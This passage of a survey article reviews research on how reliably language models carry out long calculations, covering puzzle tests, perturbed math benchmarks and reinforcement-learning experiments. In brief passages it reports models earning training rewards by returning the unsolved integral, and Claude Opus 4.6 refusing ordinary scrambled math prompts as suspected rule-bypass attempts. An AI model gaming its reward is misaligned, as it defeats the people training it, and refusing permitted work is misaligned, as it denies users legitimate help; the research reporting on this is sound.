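Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test's design caused most of the failures. (Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, N actors and their N agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. With a three-seat boat, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, but the test counted every such case as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues accepted the point and now report only cases with fewer than six pairs. They add that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

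Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This can account for some failures on large puzzles, but it is unlikely to explain those at 8 disks. The 8-disk solution takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's corrected estimate of ten tokens per move, and the limit was 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues also point out that the first wrong move in the 8-disk puzzle typically came early, around move 40.

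Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they were nearly always right. There were few trials, but the result is easy to believe because the program is a standard exercise. It shows that the models could state the method, but a model that can do this may still fail to carry the method out, which is what Shojaee and colleagues had tested.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long outputs, they asked for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position already reached. The model still failed at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. In River Crossing, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved cases with up to 100 pairs when given only solvable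 ones.

The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds because the boat has four seats, so one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across one pair at a time. The solution has 197 crossings but repeats one simple routine. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat with three seats. Solution length is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across different puzzles.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret the failures at 8 disks as partly a limit of cognition. A small error rate per move could also produce them, because splitting the solution into short requests doesn't reduce the total number of moves. But a single fixed error rate doesn't fit the Apple data. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after 40 moves on average, whatever the size of the puzzle, it would complete only about 46% of the 31-move solutions for 5 disks. It solved nearly all of them, so its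 error rate per move must have been higher in the larger puzzle.

### Long execution with the plan supplied

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

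They start from the compounding formula, rearranged to give the number of steps a model can complete. If each step is right with probability q, the chance of a flawless run falls to one half after

H = ln(0.5)/ln(q)

steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point on single steps makes the achievable task ten times longer, so a benchmark of short questions can hide a large improvement.

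Real models did worse than the formula predicts because their accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs by turn 15.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote each model's earlier answers in the conversation. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, small models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfectly accurate after a long, correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. This is direct evidence for the snowball hypothesis, which the surveys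 had supported mainly with findings on prose.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. But the conversation also omits the reasoning from earlier turns, which could also explain the result, since removing the history helped models without reasoning. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

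Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If all steps were equally reliable, GPT-5's result would mean about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

Falling accuracy on longer tasks is easy to overinterpret. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) argues that researchers should first predict how a model would do on a long task if it were as reliable at each stage as it is on that stage alone. Only the difference between this prediction and the actual result needs an explanation involving length. The experiment with rewritten histories comes close to this standard, but the Apple study does not because it didn't measure single moves separately.

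In newer tests, reliability depends on the kind of step. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), three models could reliably count only up to 89, 115 and 352 identical items. The same models looked up entries without error in tables of up to 1,000 rows and could follow a four-state machine through sequences several times longer than those they could count. The proposed explanation is that a model can keep its place by naming a row or an instruction in its written reasoning, but has no way to tell identical items apart by name.

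Models of late 2026 still fail at some kinds of state tracking when the input is long. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gave Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna long lists of operations and asked for the final state. All four did well on the easier types of problem, which don't require counting in cycles. On the types that can involve cycles, such as tracking whether a switch has flipped an even or odd number of times, they did no better than chance once the input reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. The hardest type includes rearrangements like those of the five cups in the circuit theorems.

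### Bans on working and on tools

Models can handle only much smaller calculations when they aren't allowed to write out the steps. In the running-total task, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't add more than six numbers in one turn without a chain of thought, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, could add more than 100. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right without reasoning, but even the leading models can't do five-digit ones. With reasoning, models from the same year can multiply 20-digit numbers. Tests that demand an immediate answer therefore measure what a network can do in very few passes, and are a poor guide to how often a model errs when it is allowed to write out the steps.

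Written steps help only if each one is small enough. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained very small networks on worked solutions. In multiplication, the networks computed the partial products correctly but failed when they had to add as many as nine of them in a single step. Accuracy on division by a single digit rose from 4.0% to 86.7% after Kasliwal split the calculation into one-digit steps and reordered the training material. Accuracy was zero on four-digit numbers, which the networks had not seen in training.

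Fine-tuning a model to use a particular method can also make it less accurate. Balter and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on about 1,000 worked examples of each of three multiplication methods. In 432 comparisons per model, the training corrected 1 wrong answer and spoiled 113 right ones in one model, and corrected 4 and spoiled 117 in the other. Examples that taught only the format of worked solutions also reduced accuracy, so the choice of method was probably not the main problem.

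In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), Sol 5.6 solved 10 out of 10 reasoning problems at a depth of 15, and Opus 4.8 solved 6 out of 10. At a depth of 255, Sol 5.6 solved 1 out of 100 and Opus 4.8 solved 0 out of 100. With tools for writing and running code, which change the task itself, the score was 44 out of 50.

Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools with the example of a mathematics exam, in which the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see the student integrate by hand. The ban is reasonable for studying what a network can execute by itself. Someone who only needs the correct sum has no reason to ban tools, but code doesn't remove every error. In *AI-rithmetic*, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually computed the sum with a short Python script and was far more accurate than the other models. Its remaining mistakes occurred when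 it didn't use the tool or miscopied the number the script returned.

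## Benchmarks that alter problems without changing the method of solution

Another group of benchmarks alters problems without changing the method of solution, and tries to keep the amount of work roughly constant. Lengthening the numbers in a sum adds work, so a lower score could mean either that the model lacks the method or that it makes mistakes carrying it out. In these benchmarks, researchers take a problem with a known solution and make a small change, called a perturbation, such as renaming variables, changing constants or adding irrelevant information. They then compare the model's accuracy on the two versions. For example, a student who can integrate x²e^x by parts can also integrate t²e^t. If a model gets the first right and the second wrong, it may only have recalled a solution from its training text.

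That conclusion holds only if the new version is no harder than the old one and a model that has learned the method applies it without random errors.

### School problems with new names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known benchmark of this kind. It turns 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems that need only the four basic operations, into templates whose names and numbers can be changed. The team generated 50 versions of each template, which made 50 test sets of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them. Several of the researchers later worked on the Tower of Hanoi test at Apple.

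Accuracy varied from set to set, and for Phi-3.5-mini the best and worst sets were about 15 percentage points apart. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the scores on the new versions, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the originals had leaked into the training data. They concluded that the models try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason formally.

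Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected to the statistics in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. If a model gets each of N questions right with probability p, independently of the others, the variance of its score is N·p·(1 − p). Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% on the new versions. For 100 questions, that gives a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.821 × 0.179), or about 3.8 questions, and scores on 50 such sets would typically span about 17 points from worst to best. A spread of 15 points is therefore unsurprising for a model that sometimes makes mistakes in arithmetic.

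They also found that the new numbers could make the arithmetic harder. In the template they examined, the original question has a total of 62 toys, but the template draws totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models got plain sums right and used this to estimate the chance of completing all three operations in the question. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 86.6% with numbers near the original ones and 82.1% with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, from 88.0% to 82.1%. For Llama-3-8B, the difference between the estimates was only 0.8 points.

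This is one template out of 100, so it shows only that arithmetic could explain much of the drop for some models. In the revised paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues write that their ranges are close to the original numbers and that models still do arithmetic accurately within them. The count of 21 models out of 25 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models faced the same 100 original questions. If those were slightly easier than the new versions, most models would do better on them.

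### The irrelevant clause

Another part of the study, GSM-NoOp, added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by as much as 65% for Phi-3-mini, and GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Only some models improved when shown eight worked versions of the same question without the clause.

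*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 questions, and accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and accepted only 117. For example, it accepted a remark that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls, but rejected one that a later review turned three of a player's baskets into 2-pointers, which could well change the total. On the 117 accepted questions, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero.

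GPT-4o was tested both times, so progress between 2024 and 2026 can't explain why its drop disappeared. The most likely explanation is that many of the clauses were ambiguous and the models reasonably took them into account. But a language model did the filtering, so it may have removed the clauses that mislead language models. With only 117 questions, a real drop of a few points could also go unnoticed. Claude Opus 4.6, used as a second judge, often disagreed with GPT-5.5 and accepted 36% of the clauses, but the drop vanished on its selection too. Nobody outside Apple can check how many of the original clauses were ambiguous. Ambiguity doesn't easily explain errors on the kiwi question, though, because smaller kiwis still count toward the total.

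In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this ambiguity by adding sentences on unrelated subjects. Some came from other GSM8K questions and contained numbers, while others were general statements without numbers, used for comparison. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K when they added twice as many sentences as the original question had.

| Model | Original questions | Extra sentences without numbers | Extra sentences with numbers |
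|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 97.4% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 95.2% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1% | 90.2% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.5% | 39.6% | 12.0% |

Extra length therefore did little harm to the large commercial models' scores, but irrelevant numbers lowered them by 3 to 4 points. Small models' scores fell far more. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the numbers, though, because a sentence from another word problem also looks more like part of a question than a fact about chemistry does. Some of the lost points may also not be due to wrong calculations. In one example, o3 correctly calculated the number of ruined castles, as the question asked, then used the added sentences to calculate an instalment plan and count paintball guns.

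### Calculus problems with extra constants

Word problems test reading as well as calculation. ASyMOB, the benchmark that supplied the integral of x²e^(Fx), states each problem as a formula, without a story. Shalyt and colleagues assembled 100 university-level seed problems: 30 integrals, 23 differential equations, 22 series, 15 limits and 10 problems on hypergeometric functions. They took 55 from existing benchmarks and olympiads and wrote the other 45. They added two to five letters to each seed by hand as extra constants, and a program generated the remaining variants, for a total of 35,368 problems.

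| Change | Example | Answer | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed) | Limit of (2·tan(x/2)/x)^(3/x²) as x → 0 | e^(1/4) | 100 |
| Symbolic: add letters | Limit of A·(2·tan(Bx/2)/(Bx))^(3C/(Bx)²) | A·e^(C/4) | 1,348 |
| Numeric: put numbers in place of the letters | The same limit with A = 17, B = 91 and C = 57 | 17·e^(57/4) | 14,590 |
| Equivalence: insert expressions equal to 1 | The seed, with its exponent multiplied by sin²(−Fx) + cos²(Fx) | e^(1/4) | 19,330 |

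In this example, the method that solves the seed also solves the symbolic version, with one more substitution and some care. In the seed, the expression in the brackets is close to 1 + x²/12 for small x, and raising it to the power 3/x² gives a limit of e^(3/12), or e^(1/4). In the symbolic version, substituting u for Bx gives the same bracket in u. The C multiplies the exponent and the A stays in front, so the answer is A·e^(C/4).

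A correct answer can take very different forms. For one seed, the reference answer is ½√x, while Mathematica returns the equivalent e^((log x − 2 log 2)/2). Shalyt and colleagues therefore check each answer in two ways with SymPy, a computer algebra system. The symbolic check subtracts the reference from the model's answer and simplifies the result, which should be zero, or a constant if the problem is an indefinite integral. The numeric check puts random numbers into both formulas five times and accepts a relative difference below 0.002%. For indefinite integrals, it requires the same difference all five times. An answer has to pass only one check, because SymPy sometimes fails to simplify a difference that equals zero. In about 9% of cases, they used a language model to translate the answer into SymPy's notation, but never to judge whether it was correct.

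The average success rate fell from 74.6% on the seeds to 46.8% on the whole benchmark. This average covers 13 models, five of them counted twice, once with code and once without. More than half of the problems are equivalence variants, many of them deliberately convoluted. Averaging the published scores by type gives about 58% for symbolic variants, 52% for numeric ones and 42% for equivalence variants. The same models would therefore have shown a smaller drop on a benchmark with fewer equivalence variants.

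Results also varied widely between models. Without code, GPT-4o's success rate fell by more than half, from 40% on the seeds to 16.8% on all the problems, while that of OpenAI's o4-mini fell by less than a fifth, from 95% to 78.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as o4-mini, but the next-best model without code reached only 54.9%.

SymPy itself solved all the seeds but only 39.2% of the whole set. Its perfect score on the seeds means little, because Shalyt and colleagues had used computer algebra to validate them. But SymPy applies programmed rules and isn't trained on examples, so a large drop on altered problems doesn't by itself show that a solver relies on memorized ones. A solver's score can also drop because its general method is sound but has gaps. For instance, SymPy can't reduce two of the five harder identities to 1.

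DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 78.3% overall, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 45.4%. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is based on V3 and specializes in formal proofs, scored only 46.3%. The gap between R1 and V3 may reflect differences in training, but the models differ in several ways, including how much they write before answering, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one kind of training.

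### Why code helped only the weaker models

Shalyt and colleagues tested five models twice, once telling them to use Python and once telling them not to use code. The last two columns of the table cover the 10,000 numeric variants with random two- or three-digit constants.

| Solver | Seeds, no code | All problems, no code | All problems, with code | Random constants, no code | Random constants, with code |
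|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 16.8% | 35.3% | 21.6% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 54.9% | 58.1% | 51.2% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 48.9% | 46.2% | 58.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 78.5% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 62.6% |
| o4-mini | 95% | 78.1% | 76.1% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| SymPy alone | 100% | 39.2% | – | 57.8% | – |

They attribute the pattern to how much each model could gain from a computer algebra system. GPT-4o is poor at manipulating formulas but good enough at programming to pass the problem to SymPy. The stronger models fail mainly on the hardest problems, which SymPy usually can't solve either when given them directly.

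The scores on random constants fit this explanation well. SymPy alone solves 57.8% of these problems. With code, the three models that had scored lowest rose to around 60%, and the two strongest fell toward that level. GPT-4.1's scores also fit it. Code helped the model slightly on numeric variants but lowered its success from 38.7% to 31.3% on equivalence variants, of which SymPy alone solves only 21.9%. The instruction to use Python may have hurt strong models by pushing them to write code where their own reasoning was better. A test that let models choose whether to use code could give a different result.

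Combining a language model with a computer algebra system requires deciding what to pass to the system. GPT-4o got one difficult integral wrong, and the standard computer algebra systems also failed on it. Mathematica solved the integral after Shalyt and colleagues told GPT-4o to simplify it by a substitution before passing it on. A tool can also return a wrong answer instead of none, as WolframAlpha did for the limit in the table of variants when all three letters were added.

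### Competition problems, reworded and scrambled

The most capable models now solve most school and many university problems, so more recent benchmarks alter competition problems. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) made five variants of each of 1,051 problems from the Putnam Competition, a hard contest for undergraduates. Four variants only rename the variables, using helpful names, unrelated nouns, misleading names or random letters. In the misleading version of a problem about the shape of a buoy, the variable for volume becomes "surfacearea". The fifth variant, called a kernel rewrite, changes the setting and the answer but keeps the plan of the proof.

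All 18 models lost accuracy. Descriptive names had almost no effect, and the other names lowered accuracy slightly. The kernel rewrites reduced it much more, even for the strongest models. When Hao and colleagues gave models the beginning of an expert solution, the models solved many of the renamed problems they had previously failed, but few of the kernel rewrites. They conclude that the main remaining weakness is transferring a plan to a new setting.

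The buoy problem shows why that conclusion is uncertain. The original buoy has two cones, and the best ratio of height to radius is 2√5/5. The rewrite has one cone and follows the same five steps, but the last step leads to the cubic equation 15k³ − 32k² + 96k − 128 = 0, where k is the ratio. A model could transfer the plan correctly and still make a mistake in the longer algebra. OpenAI's o3 also helped to generate the rewrites and judged whether they were sound. Five judges had to agree twice in a row. Hao and colleagues calculate that this makes an undetected flaw extremely unlikely, but they treat the judges' errors as independent, and copies of one model are likely to miss the same flaws. Hao and colleagues also checked 10% of the accepted rewrites by hand.

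*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) alters the text of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, it reverses every word, mixes two problems letter by letter, or writes the text up and down the columns of a grid. The prompt explains how to undo the change. Scores fell on average by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% and 53% for the open models Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B. In a later version of their paper, Hao and colleagues describe the results as showing that frontier models are largely resilient.

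That summary fits the two models, with one exception. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters classified them as attempts to bypass its rules. The open models' failures are also hard to attribute to mathematics, since a model has to restore the text before it can start on the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on AIME 2024 when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The problems were the same, so the difference must come from restoring the text.

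The results of the Putnam and AIME studies are compatible. Strong models cope well with new names and mostly cope well with scrambled text, but they do worse when the calculation changes.

*Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger drops, but it counts a problem as failed if the tested model gets any of up to 15 rewordings wrong. One language model rewords the problem until the tested model fails or the attempts run out, while another checks that the meaning has stayed the same. On GSM8K, this lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 92.3% to 48.6%. A model that failed each rewording independently with a probability of only 5% would fail at least one of 15 with a probability of 54%. The result therefore shows that repeated attempts can often find a wording that a small model gets wrong, but not how likely an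 ordinary rewording is to cause an error.

### Errors inside symbolic derivations

All these benchmarks score final answers or whole solutions. *Controlling Equational Reasoning in Large Language Models with Prompt Interventions* (Meadows, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) examines the individual steps. Each prompt gives starting equations and a goal, and the model has to write the equations that lead from the starting equations to the goal. One prompt defines q(a) = e^a and G(a) = −e^a + dq/da, and asks for a derivation of e^(G(a)) = 1. Since dq/da = e^a, G(a) is 0, so e^(G(a)) = e^0 = 1.

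A program generated the problems and altered them in four ways: it renamed the variables with Greek letters, swapped the two sides of every equation, chose a different goal, or removed the hints that state the results of derivatives and integrals. People judged 50 derivations per model for each condition, 750 in all.

| Model | Unaltered | Renamed | Sides swapped | New goal | Hints removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
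| GPT-4 | 98% | 96% | 92% | 100% | 80% |
| FLAN-T5-Large (fine-tuned) | 98% | 68% | 62% | 92% | 76% |
| Llemma-7B | 70% | 70% | 64% | 76% | 36% |

FLAN-T5-Large is a small model that Meadows and colleagues had trained on 15,300 derivations of the same kind. It equalled GPT-4 on unaltered problems but lost 30 points when only the letters changed. This is good evidence that it depends on surface form, because renaming adds no work or ambiguity. GPT-4 lost only 2 points, or one derivation out of 50. Removing the hints lowered GPT-4's score most, but it also makes the problem harder, since the model has to work out the derivatives and integrals itself. Meadows and colleagues report this as 1,000% more reasoning errors, which in absolute terms is an increase from one faulty derivation to ten.

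They use "hallucination" for mathematical errors in general, including unbalanced brackets, repeated equations and trivial equations such as x = x, so their rates don't measure confidence. Still, a reader could easily miss some of the errors they describe. FLAN-T5-Large wrote a chain of equations that holds only if q = 1, much as the wrong integral in the first section is correct only if F = 1. Automatic scores based on similarity to a reference text were misleading, because they ranked the small fine-tuned models above GPT-4 even on altered problems, where the human judges found the small models worse.

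### Other explanations for a drop

Harder arithmetic may explain part of the drop in GSM-Symbolic, but not the drop on ASyMOB's symbolic variants, because these add letters and no numbers. Models were only slightly more successful on the symbolic variants than on the numeric ones. o4-mini did worse on the symbolic variants, scoring 71.8%, compared with 78.1% on the numeric variants (excluding the 10,000 with random constants).

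Longer input explains little of the drop in success on ASyMOB. In one set of variants, Shalyt and colleagues replaced every added letter with the number 1, which leaves the problem mathematically identical to the seed. Some of these expressions were only 3% to 4% longer than the seed, yet in some cases success fell by half or more. Symbolic variants were also harder than numeric ones with single-digit constants, although both add the same number of characters. Length matters more when the extra text is the model's own work. Golikov and colleagues put several unrelated problems into one prompt and scored only the last. Accuracy on that problem fell in all five open models, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters.

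Contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, inflates the score on the originals and so exaggerates the drop. Shalyt and colleagues simulated an extreme case by putting the seed and its answer in the prompt. On the variants with every letter replaced by 1, this raised success by 2 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 27 for GPT-4o and 43.5 for Nemotron Super. On variants with larger numbers or three letters, the gains were only 2 to 7 points. Knowing the seed therefore helps little with the harder variants, but the experiment doesn't measure how many seeds were already in the models' training data, or how much of the 74.6% was recall.

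Flawed items can create or hide a drop in score on altered problems. According to Shalyt and colleagues, up to 5% to 10% of the items in existing mathematical benchmarks contain labelling or formatting errors. In one, human raters gave full marks to a solution that integrated x⁷ to x⁸/7 instead of x⁸/8. A wrong reference answer to an original problem lowers the starting score and makes the drop look smaller. An ambiguous alteration lowers only the score on the altered version, as seems to have happened with many of the irrelevant clauses. ASyMOB's programmed variants largely avoid both kinds of flaw, but variants of the same seed resemble each other. Shalyt and colleagues therefore estimate that the 35,368 problems carry as much information as about 1,440 independent ones. The resulting uncertainty of around 2.4 points per model is far too small to account for the drop.

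Ordinary slips are another possible explanation. Shalyt and colleagues confirmed that the models could simplify each inserted identity on its own, so a model that fails on the combined problem is failing to use a rule it has. Hu and colleagues had shown this kind of failure for facts about scientists but not for formulas. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model is matching patterns. If a model handled each identity correctly 95% of the time, inserting five of them would reduce its success rate to 0.95⁵, or 77%, of what it was before. The overall drop for o4-mini was close to this.

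The evidence for pattern matching is therefore strongest where the alteration adds no work, as when FLAN-T5-Large fails after a change of letters, or when a weaker model solves a seed problem but fails once a few 1s are inserted. For the strongest models, the remaining drops in accuracy are small enough, or the altered problems hard enough, that mistakes in longer calculations explain the drops at least as well as pattern matching does. Most of the tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and the AIME study suggests that newer models are more robust.

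### Wrong answers and missing answers

None of these studies gives credit for abstaining or records how confident a model was. GSM-Symbolic takes the last number in the response as the answer, so a model that wrote "190, or 185 if the small kiwis don't count" would get the question wrong. ASyMOB counts a missing answer as wrong and ignores any warning about the formula. The drops in score therefore combine calculation errors with missing answers, and they do not show how many of the errors were hallucinations in the narrow sense. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's drop in the AIME study came from refusals, which are not hallucinations.

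Sun and colleagues unintentionally came close to testing abstention when they deleted the final sentence, which asks the question, from each GSM8K problem. Models still gave the original answer in 20% to 37% of cases, with GPT-4o the highest. They take this as a sign that the models had memorized the questions. But if a story tells how much Josh paid for a house and its repairs and how much its value rose, anyone might guess that the missing question is about profit. Testing models on newly written stories would show how much of the score comes from such guesses. The scoring also gives credit for a correct guess but not for asking what to calculate, so a lower score could mean better behavior.

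## Training experiments that reward correct answers

Models that reason at length make fewer calculation errors than other models on benchmarks such as ASyMOB, and developers train them largely with RLVR. But the two groups differ in more than their training, so a better test of RLVR is a training experiment that measures the same model before and after RLVR. A higher score afterward may mean that the model makes fewer mistakes, but it may also mean that the model has learned to write answers in the form the verifier expects, or that it recalls solutions from its pretraining more readily.

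### Learning to integrate from easier integrals

Since GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, a model has to solve some of its training problems before it can improve. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that G independent answers include both kinds is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G,

as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show. With eight answers, this is 99% at p = 0.5 but only 8% at p = 0.01. A model that nearly always fails therefore learns very little from its attempts.

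LADDER, the method of Simonds and Yoshiyama, gets around this by having the model write easier problems for itself. The model first lists ways to change an integral, such as lowering an exponent or simplifying a denominator. For each training integral, a program picks three to five of these changes and asks the model for ten variants at a time. It also varies the sampling temperature and asks the model to think like Euler or Gauss, because plain requests for easier versions produced too many similar ones. The program then repeats the procedure on the variants, up to three levels down, to build a tree with the original integral at the top. The model attempts the integrals in the tree, and GRPO updates it using rewards from the numerical check at five random points, so nobody has to supply a solution.

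For their main experiment, Simonds and Yoshiyama collected 110 university-level integrals, about half from textbooks and half written by GPT-4o. They used ten for training, with about 500 variants of each, and kept 100 for the test. Llama 3.2 3B solved 1% of the test integrals in one attempt and 2% with ten attempts at each. After training on the variants, it solved 82% in one attempt. When the model was trained with the same settings on only the ten original integrals, it never scored above 3% and fell to zero within 30 steps.

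The last comparison is the most informative part of the experiment because both runs used the same algorithm, so the supply of easier problems made the difference. The starting score of 1% is less informative because Simonds and Yoshiyama had kept only integrals that GPT-4o could solve and Llama could not. On an unselected set, Llama would have started higher and had less to gain. The model did not simply memorize the answers, since only five of the 5,000 variants matched a test integral exactly. But the ten training integrals came from the same collection as the test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would integrate other kinds of functions.

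Simonds and Yoshiyama had to add filters after models earned rewards by returning the unsolved integral. These filters block only tricks that someone has already noticed. For their second experiment, they also compared the final results with official solutions, which is a better safeguard.

That experiment used the qualifying exam of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, which has 20 integrals to solve in 20 minutes. The model had 7 billion parameters and had already gone through distillation, learning from solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Training on 9,000 variants of integrals from earlier exams raised its score from 50% to 73%, averaged over three runs, a gain of between four and five questions. GPT-4o scored 42% and OpenAI's o1 scored 80%.

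Simonds and Yoshiyama then let the model keep training during the test. For each integral it still got wrong, the model wrote about 800 variants and practised on them for 100 steps. It solved three or four more integrals this way, which raised its score to 90%. An integral counted as solved if the model produced a correct answer at any point during practice, so the 90% is not directly comparable with o1's 80% in one attempt, as Simonds and Yoshiyama caution. Practice did seem to help beyond providing extra attempts, since the model solved more integrals with it than in 100 attempts without it. The method can also be used legitimately outside a test, because the numerical check doesn't require the answer in advance.

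### Keeping the problems at the right level

The variants in LADDER are not always easier than the original problem. In one example, the original is the integral of (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1). The denominator equals (x² + 1)², so the function simplifies to 1/(x² + 1) and the answer is arctan x. The variant below it, x²/(x⁴ + 1), was meant to be easier but is much harder, because its denominator factors only using √2 and the answer combines logarithms and arctangents. Simonds and Yoshiyama treated about 8% of the variants in the Llama experiment as unsolvable because a computer algebra system took more than five seconds on them.

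*VERIFY-RL* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies differentiation, where the rules of calculus determine how a problem breaks into parts. It accepts a subproblem only if the subproblem has fewer nested functions than the original (or, for sums, no more), its derivative appears in the original's derivative, and a rule of calculus connects the two. For sin(cos(x²)), the chain rule gives cos(x²) as a subproblem, and the derivative of cos(x²) is a factor of the full answer. When a model proposed the subproblems, as in LADDER, 21.6% failed at least one of these conditions. Removing those subproblems raised accuracy on the hardest problems from 32% to 68%, in models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters.

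A subproblem can fail these conditions and still be good practice, so the 21.6% may include useful problems. The approach doesn't directly apply to integration, because no general rule gives the integral of a product from the integrals of its factors.

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the difficulty as the model improves. They wrote 400 programs that each generate one type of problem and check the answers. The sorting program can lengthen its lists without limit. One integration program picks a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate, so it already has the answer without integrating anything. Each program starts at its easiest level and adds a harder one whenever the model gets at least 90% right at the current top level.

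They tried this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had largely stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of RLVR. Its average on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points. Continuing the old training added only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much compute. These benchmarks don't count calculation errors separately, but the result agrees with LADDER's finding that more training on a fixed set of problems achieves little once the problems have become too easy or if they remain too hard.

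### Practice on one task, improvement on another

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, tested whether RLVR teaches a model skills that carry over to other kinds of problems or only the quirks of its training problems. They used a library of more than 100 problem generators, each with its own verifier. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several tasks from one category and tested it on another task from the same category. Accuracy on the held-out arithmetic task rose from 89.7% to 96.0%, so the error rate fell by more than half. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 16.7% on the held-out algebra task, and from zero to 3.3% (about five of 150 answers) on a held-out game.

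They also trained the model on one category and tested it on others. The table shows some of the results.

| Test category | Before training | After algorithmic tasks | After algebra | After games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% | – | 45.6% |
| Arithmetic | 29.6% | 45.2% | 46.1% | – |
| Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% | – | 6.8% |

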